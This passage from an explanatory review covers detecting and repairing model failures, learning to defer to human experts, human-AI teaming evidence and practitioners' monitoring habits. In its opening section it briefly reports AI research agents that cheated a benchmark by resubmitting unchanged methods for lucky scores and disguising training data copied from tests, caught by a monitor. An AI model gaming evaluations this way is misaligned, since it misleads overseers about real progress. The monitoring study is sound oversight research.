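Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience and up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas addressed seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic illustrates the result with deception, but it compares the best of the agents' many attempts, which closed 85% of the gap, with an average of 20% for six researchers' ideas. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human idea at 20%.

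Even this smaller difference is hard to interpret, because the human researchers had only one attempt. They could not see from a score that their method had made the model worse at mathematics and then fix it. The agents could check a score and revise their method about 150 times, and the best of 150 noisy scores will be somewhat too high. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both improved the score and passed the checks on general ability, but a second attempt might have changed that. Chen and colleagues say they don't regard this as a direct comparison, but they take it as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them.

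In another experiment, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Both groups had read the same earlier research by people, so the result shows only that the agents didn't need a person to choose their starting point.

The agents also needed supervision. A monitoring program found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but some agents tried to disguise training data copied from the tests.

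The study automated the repair and much of the rechecking in the diagnosis sequence. People had already noticed the ten behaviours, described them and built tests for them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is too new or too rare to have a test. They propose a system that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test, but someone or something would still have to find those first examples.

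## Handing doubtful cases to people while the system runs

A deployed system will fail in ways that nobody has diagnosed yet. One precaution is deferral, which means passing a case to a person instead of acting on the model's answer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the example of Facebook, where an algorithm filtered out posts that were easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screened the rest. Deferral can work without anyone knowing why the model fails, but it requires some sign that a particular answer may be wrong, and distribution shift can remove that sign.

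### When a model should decline to answer

A model with a reject option can decline to answer. The standard rule for using it, published by Chow in 1970, compares two costs. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and a rejection costs c, which is less than 0.5. If the likeliest class has probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p, so rejecting is cheaper whenever 1 − p is greater than c. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, write the rule as

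reject if max over y of P(y | x) ≤ 1 − c

A clinic that considers one wrong diagnosis as bad as five unnecessary referrals would set c at 0.2. Its model would then answer only when the most likely diagnosis had a probability above 0.8.

The rule is optimal for the true probabilities, but a real system only has the model's estimates, which are often poor in deep networks. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the rule doesn't need exact values. If c is 0.2, the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. They therefore train the model to predict only whether each class's probability is above 1 − c, and reject the case if it predicts that none is. This leaves less to estimate, but the model still learns these predictions from the training data, so a distribution shift can make them wrong too.

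### Before, after or inside the predictor

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to reject a case. The case may be ambiguous, like a blurred photo that could show a cat or a dog, or novel, meaning very different from anything in the training data. The rejector is the component that decides whether to answer, and its position in the system partly determines which of these cases the system can catch.

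A rejector placed before the predictor filters the inputs. For example, it might learn a boundary around the training data and reject anything outside it. A team can add such a filter to any existing model, and the model doesn't have to process the rejected cases. But the filter has no access to the model's answers, so it mostly detects unfamiliar inputs and may reject an unusual photograph that the model would have classified correctly.

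A rejector placed after the predictor usually compares the model's confidence with a threshold. It can catch ambiguous cases and is easy to add to an existing model, but its decisions are only as reliable as the confidence measure.

Designers can also build rejection into the predictor as one more possible answer. Training then adjusts prediction and rejection together, so it need not improve predictions for cases that the predictor will reject anyway. This can give better results, but it usually requires a new training algorithm.

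Distribution shift is a particular problem for the popular approach of handing over cases when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. Most classifiers learn what separates the classes but not which inputs are usual, so, as Hendrickx and colleagues explain, they cannot detect that an input is novel. The recognition service labelled Beery and colleagues' photograph of a cow on the beach confidently enough to pass any reasonable threshold. A novelty filter could have caught the photograph, and some systems combine such a filter with a confidence threshold. Tocchetti and colleagues, who surveyed papers up to July 2022, found few attempts to adapt any of these designs to robustness.

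### Counting the person's mistakes

Chow's rule charges the same amount for every rejection, as if the person who takes over were equally reliable on every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced this fixed charge with the person's own expected loss and called the method learning to defer. For each case i, let s_i be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't. The total loss is

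L = Σ [(1 − s_i) × (loss of the model's answer) + s_i × (loss of the person's answer)]

If the person's loss is the same on every case, this reduces to the ordinary reject option.

Madras and colleagues illustrate the difference with a melanoma detector that is inaccurate on tumours without pigment. An ordinary rejector would send these cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. The system should defer more readily on illnesses the doctor knows well.

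Mozannar and Sontag derive the best rule for minimising the number of errors:

defer if max over y of P(y | x) ≤ P(the person is right | x)

A model should hand a case to a doctor when the doctor is more likely to get it right. It should keep a case it has a 60% chance of getting right if the doctor's chance is 50%, but hand over one it has a 90% chance of getting right if the doctor's chance is 95%. If a review takes time or money, the doctor's advantage has to be large enough to justify the review.

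To learn this rule, the system needs training cases with both the correct answer and the person's answer. Mozannar and Sontag add an output for "defer" to the usual outputs for the classes, and train with the loss

−log p(correct class) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log p(defer)

Training uses the usual cross-entropy, but when the person was right, it also pushes up the output for "defer". Suppose that, for some kind of image, the most likely class is correct 70% of the time and the person is correct 90% of the time. The loss is then lowest when that class has an output of 0.7/1.9, or 0.37, and "defer" has an output of 0.9/1.9, or 0.47. The system defers because the output for "defer" is higher.

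Training a model to work with a person can also change which cases it handles well. Mozannar and Sontag describe a simple model that can't fit two groups of cases at once, and a person who classifies one of the groups perfectly. Trained alone, the model would compromise and do badly on both groups, but if it is trained with the person in mind, it can specialise in the group where the person needs help. This makes the pair more accurate but also more fragile, because the model will have to answer cases it never learned to handle if the person is away or a shift in the data blurs the border between the groups.

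The person may also have information that the model lacks. In the melanoma example, the doctor can order more tests. This is probably the best reason to expect deferral to help with unfamiliar cases, because the doctor isn't limited to the image the model was given. But the early experiments offer little direct evidence about real doctors. Madras and colleagues used simulated decision-makers, and Mozannar and Sontag used simulated experts and answers based on the CIFAR-10H votes.

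### What 1,000 reviews can do

Suppose a company's model processes 10,000 cases a day, and its reviewers have time for 1,000. The company sends the reviewers the cases in which the model is least confident, and they get 10% of these wrong. The table uses invented numbers to compare an ordinary day with a day after a distribution shift.

| | Ordinary day | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors in all 10,000 cases | 500 | 1,500 |
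| Model's errors in the 1,000 deferred cases | 300 | 450 |
| Model's errors in the other 9,000 cases | 200 | 1,050 |
| Reviewers' errors | 100 | 100 |
| Errors left in the whole system | 300 | 1,150 |
| Accuracy without reviewers | 95% | 85% |
| Accuracy with reviewers | 97% | 88.5% |

The number of errors that deferral removes is

(model's errors in the deferred cases) − (reviewers' errors in those cases)

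That is 200 on the ordinary day and 350 after the shift, so the reviewers correct more errors than before, but the system makes almost four times as many. The deferred cases contained 60% of the model's errors on the ordinary day but only 30% after the shift, because the model is now confident in many of its wrong answers.

If the model's confidence had still predicted its errors as well as before, 900 of the 1,500 errors would have been among the deferred cases, and overall accuracy would have been 93%. If confidence had become useless, the 1,000 deferred cases would have been no better than a random sample. They would have included about 150 errors, and overall accuracy would have been 85.5%. Even if the model had been wrong about every deferred case, overall accuracy would have reached only 94%. Getting back to 97% would take more reviewers or a better model.

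The reviewers alone would get 90% right if they had time for all 10,000 cases and were equally reliable on each. That is worse than the model alone on the ordinary day, but better than the model and the reviewers together after the shift. The best division of work has therefore changed, but a company with time for only 1,000 reviews can't adopt it.

The 10% error rate may also be too low. Zhang and Evans found that models tend to make errors on images that people are unsure about, so the deferred cases may be hard for the reviewers too. If the reviewers got 30% of those cases wrong on the ordinary day, they would add as many errors as they removed.

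A partial safeguard is to spend some reviews on cases in which the model is confident. A random 100 of the other 9,000 would contain about two model errors on the ordinary day and about 12 after the shift. Since a reviewer would also get about ten of the 100 wrong, a second person would have to settle the disagreements, but the company would learn that its threshold no longer works. (Companies also monitor their models in other ways.)

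### Evidence on deferral under shift

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for natural shifts, explains that abstaining can help because a model that isn't robust may still be accurate on cases close to its training data. It cites several studies in which abstaining improved accuracy under shift, but also evidence that confidence drifts over time and that systems have trouble maintaining the intended rate of abstention. With a fixed threshold, the company in the example might send its reviewers 3,000 cases one day, or only 200 if the model was confidently wrong.

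How well a rejector works also depends on the kind of distribution shift. In tests on corrupted CIFAR images, *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) found that every confidence measure it tried performed worse on noise than on other perturbations. A team that tests its rejector only on blurred images may therefore overestimate how well it will work when a failing camera sensor produces noisy ones.

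Until recently, most methods assumed that the data in use would resemble the training data. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, tried to correct this with margin-based scores, which roughly measure how far the winning class is ahead. They report that these scores were more effective and reliable than existing ones on shifted data. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) instead uses likelihood ratios to decide whether to accept an answer. It reports better results than earlier methods on images and text, including when the inputs shift but the possible answers stay the same.

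Even with these improvements, teams don't yet have a measure of confidence they can trust everywhere. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which compares confidence with distance from the training data, notes that results in earlier comparisons depended on both the classifier and the signal. A team still has to test its rejector on examples of the shifts it expects, which someone has to supply.

A system can also defer doubtful cases to another model. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) describes a method for doing this and reports that it performed robustly across various datasets and image corruptions. A second model can handle more cases than a team of reviewers can. But it may make the same mistakes as the first if it learned from similar data, and it can't call the customer to ask what is in the photograph.

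Reviewers' reliability can also change. Someone may be less careful at the end of a long day, or improve after a month of practice, so a system that learned in January when to trust a reviewer may be wrong by June. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) addresses this by giving the system a recent history of each expert's outcomes, from which it learns to predict how reliable the expert will be next. In tests on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech, the method adapted to changes in reliability better than earlier ones did. It depends on a record of whether the expert's recent answers were right, which a hospital may not have for weeks. It also can't make a tired reviewer more accurate. If the reviewer is tired from handling too many cases, deferring fewer of them is the better remedy.

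### When people see the model's answer

Reviewers who see the model's answer may rely on it too much and accept it without looking for more information. Suppose the reviewers in the example approve the model's answer without checking it in half of the deferred cases, and check the other half as carefully as before. This halves the benefit of deferral, and accuracy is 96% on the ordinary day and 86.75% after the shift. People can also rely on a model too little and override correct answers, for instance because they dislike automation.

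*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger in tasks where people chose between set options, as most reviewers do (g = −0.27).

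The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding people made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with earlier experiments by Cabrera and others, in which the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews alone and 69% with the AI. They were 81% accurate at classifying birds alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

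This could be encouraging for robustness, because a shift that hurts the model more than the person moves them closer to the conditions in which combinations worked. In the invented company, the model falls from 95% to 85% while the reviewers stay at 90%. But the reviewers would have to notice that the model had become less reliable, and after months of good answers they may have learned to approve whatever it suggests.

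In over 95% of the systems in these experiments, a person also made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which differs from deferral. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. They showed an average gain, but with so few experiments the true effect could easily be negative. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence against asking people to approve every answer than against giving them a selected tenth of the cases to decide for themselves.

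An October 2026 update found much the same pattern with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). This time, dividing the labour was associated with better results in both comparisons. That fits the idea behind deferral, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that such associations don't show what caused the improvement. They checked only small samples of the agents' work themselves.

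Letting reviewers learn from their mistakes may also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed all 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most of the experiments never told participants whether their decisions had been right. Those that did had better results, though this finding is tentative. Explanations of the AI's answers were associated with gains when people also got this feedback and with losses when they didn't. Feedback is also how reviewers would discover that the model had become less reliable after a shift in the data.

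Reviewers' own impressions are a poor guide to whether a model's accuracy is changing. In one of the three experiments in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, participants judged a system that drew boxes around objects. Those who corrected the boxes thought the system less accurate, and trusted it less, than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. Everyone thought its accuracy was falling, though it stayed the same. When the task was to adjust the list of words that revealed a text's topic, which is partly a matter of opinion, participants thought accuracy was rising, though again it hadn't changed. A company that relied on its reviewers' impressions could miss a real change in accuracy or react to one that hadn't happened.

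### Corrections that change a detector

Reviewers in the company above correct the same mistake each time it recurs, unless their corrections change the model. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, the August 2026 study of factory inspection, describes how quality engineers can make such changes without retraining the model.

The detector stores numerical descriptions of small patches from images of normal products. It divides a new image into 784 patches and measures how far each one is from its nine nearest neighbours in the store. The largest of these distances is the image's anomaly score, and an image that scores above a threshold counts as defective. If the factory changes its lamps, normal products may look unlike anything in the store and trigger false alarms. When an engineer marks one of these images as normal, the system adds its patches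 to the store, and similar products then get lower scores. To avoid storing duplicates, the system adds only patches that are further from the existing ones than a preset distance.

In the main test, the researchers started with ten normal images for each of 15 categories of product and texture. Corrections significantly improved the detector in 12 categories and harmed it in none. In the median category, they closed 66% of the gap to a detector with a full set of training images. The researchers measured these gains on images that hadn't been corrected. Testing on the corrected images would have been misleading, because the detector stores them and scores almost perfectly on them from memory.

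With a full training set, the detector had less room to improve. Its score for ranking defective items above normal ones, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.826 to 0.927 for toothbrushes and from 0.900 to 0.989 for metal nuts. Corrections made the detector significantly worse on one category, images of a metal grid.

Nearly all of the benefit came from correcting false alarms. The system can also respond to a missed defect by removing nearby patches from the store, but this had almost no effect. Relying on false alarms is convenient because engineers see them anyway, whereas they would have to search for missed defects. But missed defects can cost more than false alarms.

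In the experiment, a program rather than an engineer supplied the correct label for each image, so the results show what happens when every correction is right. An engineer who marks a scratched part as normal would teach the detector to accept similar scratches, and the researchers expect such mistakes to do the most harm when the store is small. The test also began with too few normal images and did not change the lamps halfway through, so it is only indirect evidence about shifts during use.

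### Learning from takeovers

People often correct a robot by taking control of it. *ROVE* (June 2026), by XPENG Robotics and three universities, studies humanoid robots that learn from such takeovers. When a supervisor sees that the robot is about to fail, an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset and motion-capture equipment takes over its body and hands and finishes the task. This produces examples of recovery from situations that ordinary demonstrations rarely include.

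Even skilled operators hesitate or pull their hands back when they first take over, because they get little sense of touch and have to match a pose that the robot has already reached. An earlier method, HG-DAgger, trains the robot to imitate the interventions. In the ROVE experiments, a robot trained this way often became hesitant too, and did worse on both tasks than one trained only on demonstrations.

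ROVE is therefore designed to learn from the useful parts of each takeover. The researchers divide a recording into the robot's own attempt, the operator's adjustment and the recovery. A separate model, the critic, learns to estimate how well the task will go from any moment. Each step subtracts 1 point from the score, and a failed attempt subtracts 500. A takeover also subtracts 500 at the end of the adjustment, so the operator's hesitation counts towards the failure rather than the recovery.

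The critic also gives more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones. If two recordings start from the same position and end with scores of −20 and −100, their ordinary average is −60. If underestimates count nine times as much as overestimates, the critic's estimate is −28, much closer to what a good operator can achieve. The robot then trains on all the recorded actions, each labeled by whether the critic's estimates suggest it helps.

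Over three rounds of use and retraining, the robot's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster. The tests used the tasks on which the robot had trained, so they don't show how well it would work in a different kitchen. Direct imitation may also fail in other systems, because when people intervene under pressure, the pressure affects how they act, and a system that copies everything they do will learn those effects too.

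### Is the person providing oversight?

*Humanwashing* objects to the reassurance companies give by saying their decisions have a "human in the loop", and it names the practice after greenwashing. In a robot's control loop, information flows to an operator and instructions flow back. The paper argues that most decision systems have no comparable return flow, and that the phrase hides what the person can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening makes any difference. It quotes Ben Green's warning, in a 2022 article on government algorithms, that human oversight policies can let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. It also cites the 2024 meta-analysis as evidence that adding a person doesn't automatically improve decisions.

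The worked example supports much of this criticism. After the shift, the company could truthfully say that people review its doubtful cases, but 1,050 of the system's 1,150 errors would be in cases that no person had seen. If the reviewers also approved half of the deferred cases without reading them, the benefit would fall by half, but the company could still describe the system the same way. A customer who knew only that there was a human in the loop could not detect either problem.

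The criticism is weaker against deferral that a company has tested. *Humanwashing* suggests asking what effect the person has and whether there is evidence for it. For accuracy, a company can answer this by recording the model's and the reviewers' answers separately and checking a sample of both against the correct answers. It would have to repeat the check when conditions change, since a result from before the change is weak evidence of accuracy afterward.

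The meta-analysis also doesn't settle the question, because it mainly covers people who decide with an AI's advice, and because comparing the pair with whichever of the two does better alone isn't always appropriate. Vaccaro and colleagues note that full automation is sometimes ruled out for legal, ethical or safety reasons. A hospital that can't let a model diagnose patients alone should compare doctors who have the model with doctors who don't. In the meta-analysis, people with AI did clearly better on average than people without it.

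People expect more from oversight than accurate decisions on doubtful cases. Reviewers may correctly decide 900 of the 1,000 cases sent to them and still have no authority to stop the system when it starts making mistakes on the 9,000 it handles alone. If a company wants reviewers to protect against those mistakes, it has to show them a sample of the model's confident answers and let them switch the model off.

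## What practitioners do to find, fix and monitor failures

Researchers built most of the methods described so far, and often tested them with students, crowdworkers or programs that simulated people. A company releasing a product has a deadline, a budget and perhaps a single engineer, who may have inherited the model from someone who has left. In several studies, researchers asked practitioners what they do in such conditions. The samples are small, and practitioners may describe their habits as better than they are.

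### A room classifier for blind users

In *Faulty or Ready?* (2023), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues asked 18 practitioners to judge an inherited model. They were data scientists, data engineers and software engineers from 17 organisations, and all had worked in industry or public bodies for at least three years. Four had built image models only a few times, seven had built them for less than four years, and seven for longer. Each interview lasted about an hour.

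In the scenario, a company wants to help blind people understand the rooms they are in. An intern collected photographs of bathrooms, bedrooms, dining rooms, kitchens and living rooms from the web, trained a classifier on them and left. The company asks the participant whether it can release the classifier or should improve it first. Each participant saw the test accuracy, some photographs with the model's answers, and a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gave each answer for each type of room.

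The researchers had chosen the photographs and answers to hint at several faults. The training photographs were sharp, professional shots of elegant rooms, while blind users would photograph ordinary rooms with simple cameras. Every living room had a television and no other room did, so the model could have learned to identify living rooms by their televisions. The living rooms that it mistook for bedrooms had sofas that looked like beds. During the interviews, the researchers stressed where the training photographs came from and who would take the later ones.

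Most participants first checked the confusion matrix for the most common mistakes. Two experienced participants preferred to start with the rarest, because they thought solving the hard cases might also solve the easy ones.

Only two of the 18 participants, both among the most experienced, worried about natural perturbations. One pointed out that the training pictures were all bright, but a phone picture taken on a cloudy day would be dark. The other thought they looked like catalogue pictures and didn't expect the model to work well in people's homes. Six participants raised unknown unknowns. Several said they didn't worry about distribution shift because they would try to get representative training data anyway. This is sensible, but the intern's data was not representative, and privacy or contracts can make it hard to collect photographs from users' homes.

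Balayn and colleagues also recorded whether people looked for failures that nothing had yet revealed. Of the participants with medium or high experience, 75% discussed such failures only when the interviewer prompted them. The matrix could not have alerted them to these failures, because the test photographs also came from the web.

An hour-long conversation may not show everything people do in a real project, where a colleague or customer might mention the lighting. But the researchers also made the shift easier to notice than usual by telling people about both sources of photographs.

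Participants paid more attention to what the model had learned. All but one discussed whether its features made sense, for instance whether it recognised kitchens by the oven and the fridge. They disagreed about how much this mattered. One no longer looked at explanations once a model reached 99.9% accuracy. A few argued that odd features are harmless if the model does well on new photographs that represent its actual use. This is a fair argument, but it doesn't apply to a team that only has pictures from the web.

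### Fixing first and asking later

Most participants guessed a cause and began repairing the model without testing the guess. The more experienced ones tried several model designs and training settings, kept whatever scored best, and examined the photographs last. One assumed, without looking, that the model confused kitchens with dining rooms because they share furniture. Participants with less experience tended to start with the data because they knew it best, and some wrongly believed that better data would fix everything.

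Practitioners often used the repair itself as the test, changing something, retraining the model and checking whether accuracy rose. This can work for an ordinary error, but it works badly for the faults in this scenario, because accuracy on web photographs can rise without the model getting any better at recognising a dim kitchen photographed from an odd angle.

Three participants described a direct test. One imagined noticing that the photographs the model called kitchens were mostly white. This participant would mask everything that wasn't white and see whether the model became more confident that the room was a kitchen. If it did, the training data probably needed kitchens in other colours. Balayn and colleagues think such tests are probably more efficient than retraining the model for every guess, but participants said the tests were difficult to carry out.

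Hardly any participants mentioned research tools that could have helped here, such as those that group a model's errors or find images to test a guess. The main exception was heat maps, which participants used to look for odd features, check a finished model and show clients which parts of an image it was using. One experienced participant judged heat maps by their general shape and took very small highlighted areas as a sign that the model had memorised its training data. Adebayo and colleagues found that heat maps, among other explanations, were unreliable for exposing a fault that nobody suspects.

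Balayn and colleagues say practitioners neglected other tools because they didn't know about them. The participants had learned a procedure for handling failures from colleagues, blog posts and experience, and none had learned one in a course. But telling them about the tools might not have been enough, because when the interviewers showed experienced participants some unfamiliar kinds of explanation, only half could think of a use for them.

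### Deciding that a model is ready

Participants used different standards for releasing the classifier. One wanted as much accuracy as possible. Another asked for more than 95%, because blind people's safety was at stake. Others would compare the model with existing ones, or with how often people agree about the same photographs. Some left the decision to the client.

Several practitioners were willing to overlook certain errors. One would accept a wrong answer if the model was nearly undecided, such as when it gave "dining room" 60% and "kitchen" 39%. Others excused mistakes that a person might also make or that involved very unusual rooms.

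Participants also pointed out that the right measure depends on how the model will be used. Suppose a test set has 100 kitchens, and the model recognises 90 of them but also mislabels 60 dining rooms as kitchens.

recall = kitchens recognised ÷ all kitchens = 90/100 = 90%

precision = kitchens recognised ÷ all "kitchen" answers = 90/150 = 60%

A user who badly needs to find the kitchen may prefer high recall and accept some false alarms, while one who is about to reach for a stove may care more about precision. No participant had an exact way to decide how serious each kind of failure was or which trade-offs were acceptable.

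The larger problem is that most of these standards don't specify where the test photographs should come from. Requiring 95% on web pictures doesn't limit how often a model fails in users' homes. The hypothetical cow detector would have met that requirement and then done badly at the customers' sites.

The study covers one imaginary image model. Participants had no code to run and no manager pressing them to finish. They might have been less careful under commercial pressure, or more careful with a model they knew well.

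### Building on someone else's model

Many developers now start from a pre-trained model, which another organisation has trained on a large, general collection of data, and they may know little about what that collection contains. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied how such developers deal with failures. They analysed interviews with 16 people, surveyed 86 more and classified 874 incidents from a public database of harms and near-harms involving AI.

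Most of the interviewees were users of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing pre-trained models. The researchers contacted 667 users and 13 gave interviews, so people interested in the subject are probably overrepresented. The survey participants came from a paid research platform, and about half had built no more than five AI products. Few people in either group worked on systems whose failure could kill someone or cause serious damage.

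The table compares how often interviewees raised some kinds of failure, how important survey participants thought it was to address them, and how often they appeared in the incidents. An incident can count under several headings.

| Kind of failure | Interviewees who raised it, of 16 | Average importance, 1 to 5 | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable or non-robust behaviour | 8 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
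| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Leaks of private data from the model | 8 | 4.55 | 2.1% |

Unreliable behaviour caused the most incidents, yet only half of the interviewees mentioned it. The category also includes invented facts and ordinary mistakes, so we can't conclude that half of all incidents are failures of robustness. The database depends on public reports, so it would not include a private leak that never reached the news. The importance ratings are less informative because people rated everything as very important.

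Of the 16 developers interviewed, 14 tested their models for failures and 11 improved them in repeated rounds, but only five looked into a model's known weaknesses when preparing to use it, and only three examined what was in the datasets. Half relied on the companies that supplied their models and data to take precautions. One said that many people choose Meta's models and so don't have to think much about the ethical side.

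One interviewee, who was building speech recognition for children in several rural areas, did plan for a shift. The available data did not cover the children's accents well, so the team worked with local organisations to record a wider range of accents and trained the model further on the recordings.

### Testing products built on language models

Thirteen of the interviewees worked on language products, and their testing ranged from casual to fairly elaborate. At the casual end, one developer asked the model some randomly chosen questions and read the answers. A few questions can reveal a common failure but will usually miss a rare one. If a model gives an unacceptable answer to 1% of questions, 20 randomly chosen questions have an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of revealing no failure. The developer would need about 300 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and would still have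 tested only the kinds of question in the pool they were drawn from.

Other teams built test sets for their own products. A customer support team used real transcripts to check whether the model invented facts. Another team took questions that assumed an American setting and rewrote them for other cultures. A third asked a language model to write test questions. Some also used a language model to grade the answers, and one team sent low-scoring examples to people for review. This makes sense, but it is a form of deferral and has the same weakness, since nobody looks at a bad answer that the grader scored highly.

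When a test fails, these developers can make repairs that the makers of the room classifier could not. They can reword the instructions sent to the model with each request, switch to another model, or filter the model's inputs and outputs. Interviewees described filters that removed private details by matching patterns in the text, and one interviewee used Llama Guard, a separate model that screens text for harmful content. A filter doesn't change the model's tendency to produce such text, but a small team can add one even if it can't retrain the model.

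Knowing what to test is a harder problem. One developer admitted to testing only for problems they had already seen. Another complained that no measure could show whether a model was safe enough. In the survey, 85% of respondents agreed that the lack of suitable tests and benchmarks was a challenge. There are many public benchmarks, but one interviewee said they often don't match a project's task or field.

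Survey participants' top difficulties were staff shortages and poor documentation. They reported testing for bad model behaviour more often than for misuse, with averages of 3.22 and 2.94 on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (a priority). Gao and colleagues suspect that developers pay too little attention to misuse, given how many incidents involve it.

### Retraining on fresh data

Much of this testing happens before release. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers who keep models running after release. The engineers worked on self-driving cars, chatbots, banking, advertising and other products, with six each from small, medium and large companies. The interviews date from the 2021–2022 academic year, so they mostly concern models that companies trained themselves and provide little information about products built on large language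 models.

Although researchers have developed many specialised methods for distribution shift, the engineers generally preferred to train a new model on recent data. Some did this hourly and others every few months. One company retrained daily so that poor performance could not last longer than a day. None of the engineers had a scientific procedure for choosing the interval. At one company, training took three or four hours, so the team started the next run when the last one finished.

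Retraining seems to have worked well enough against gradual change. One engineer, when asked, couldn't think of a problem caused by natural drift. Engineers worried more about sudden faults in the data, such as tables with their headings in the wrong place, records from one region arriving less regularly than usual, and customers using the same word in different senses.

The method needs new labels, and in many businesses these come late. One engineer in finance waited at least two weeks to learn whether the model's answers were right. Suppose a bank has the same delay and retrains its fraud detector every night. If criminals adopt a new trick on 1 March, the first labelled examples arrive on 15 March, after the detector has retrained 14 times without them. Engineers who worked on recommendations got feedback sooner, because a user who dislikes a suggestion ignores or dismisses it at once.

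Some companies employed people to shorten the delay. One engineer described spending two to three years on a system for labelling live data by hand as often as possible. Another engineer's company had junior analysts label data, but their labels often conflicted and the company didn't know how to settle the differences. Some of the disagreements might have been useful as soft labels.

Retraining the model also leaves the code around it unchanged. One team sorted a measurement into fixed ranges before giving it to the model. When the data changed, the ranges no longer suited it and the predictions went wrong. Another team had to keep updating its text processing because the common words changed. Shankar and colleagues conclude that a team has to refit every component that summarises data, not only the model.

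### Rules, old versions and weekly meetings

Engineers also prepared for models to fail. Several kept an older or simpler model as a backup. Some put hand-written rules between the model and the user. One team's customer support chatbot might give a shop's opening time with no way to verify it, so the team blocked every suggested reply that contained a time. This rule also blocks some correct replies, but adding it was much faster than training the model to withhold only the unsupported ones.

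Practitioners found the cases that needed rules by watching early releases. Many companies released a new model to a small share of users first, then to more if nothing went wrong. Some first ran it in "shadow mode", where it made predictions on live data but users didn't see them. The chatbot team very slowly increased the share of users who had the new model, and when a product manager noticed a strange suggestion, the team considered writing a rule against it.

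Practitioners then turned failures into tests for later models. At one company, every failed prediction went into a queue that three people reviewed once a week. Analysts collected similar examples, which the team used to check future versions. One engineer grouped the data by the size of the model's error and built a test set for each group on which the model did badly. A self-driving company kept test sets of scenes with pedestrians, cyclists and roundabouts, because a good average score does not make up for hitting a cyclist.

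These practices resemble some of the research methods in earlier sections, though the engineers developed them to stop the same failure from happening twice. The scenes with cyclists are a slice. The weekly queue is a slow form of adversarial data collection in which ordinary users supply the failures by accident, but it contains only failures that somebody has noticed.

### Too many alarms, or none

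Companies try to notice failures automatically by comparing live data with past data and sending an alert when they differ. Most of the engineers' complaints about this concerned false alarms. If a team monitors 200 quantities, and each independently has a 1% chance of setting off a false alarm on a given day, then

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

and the team can expect two a day on average. One engineer said that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, and remembered only one in years that had justified getting up at night. At another company, new staff found their first turn on duty so alarming that a colleague now shares it with them. That company was also training a further model to work out which alerts people could ignore.

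People stop checking alerts after enough false alarms. Stricter thresholds would have caused the engineers to miss real problems, and none of them had found a good balance. Setting thresholds is hard because a change in the data doesn't always hurt the model. For example, a shop's customers may get older without the model's recommendations getting worse. To know whether performance has dropped, the team needs the correct answers, which may take two weeks to arrive.

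Faults can also have effects too small to set off an alert. One engineer remembered a large code change that had flipped some of the training labels. A colleague happened to spot the error while reading the code. The engineer thought that otherwise the model would have become slightly less accurate and nobody would have found out why.

A more recent survey points to the same problem. In *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025) gave 30 people a list of challenges with models in use and asked them to pick the five greatest. Silent failure, when a model gives a wrong answer without warning, came first with 19 votes. Out-of-distribution data and lack of transparency each had 17, and adversarial attacks had nine. Nineteen people said they find out that a model isn't working properly from user feedback, 16 from monitoring tools and seven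 from system crashes. Twenty-one said they would retrain a model that deviates from its normal behaviour.

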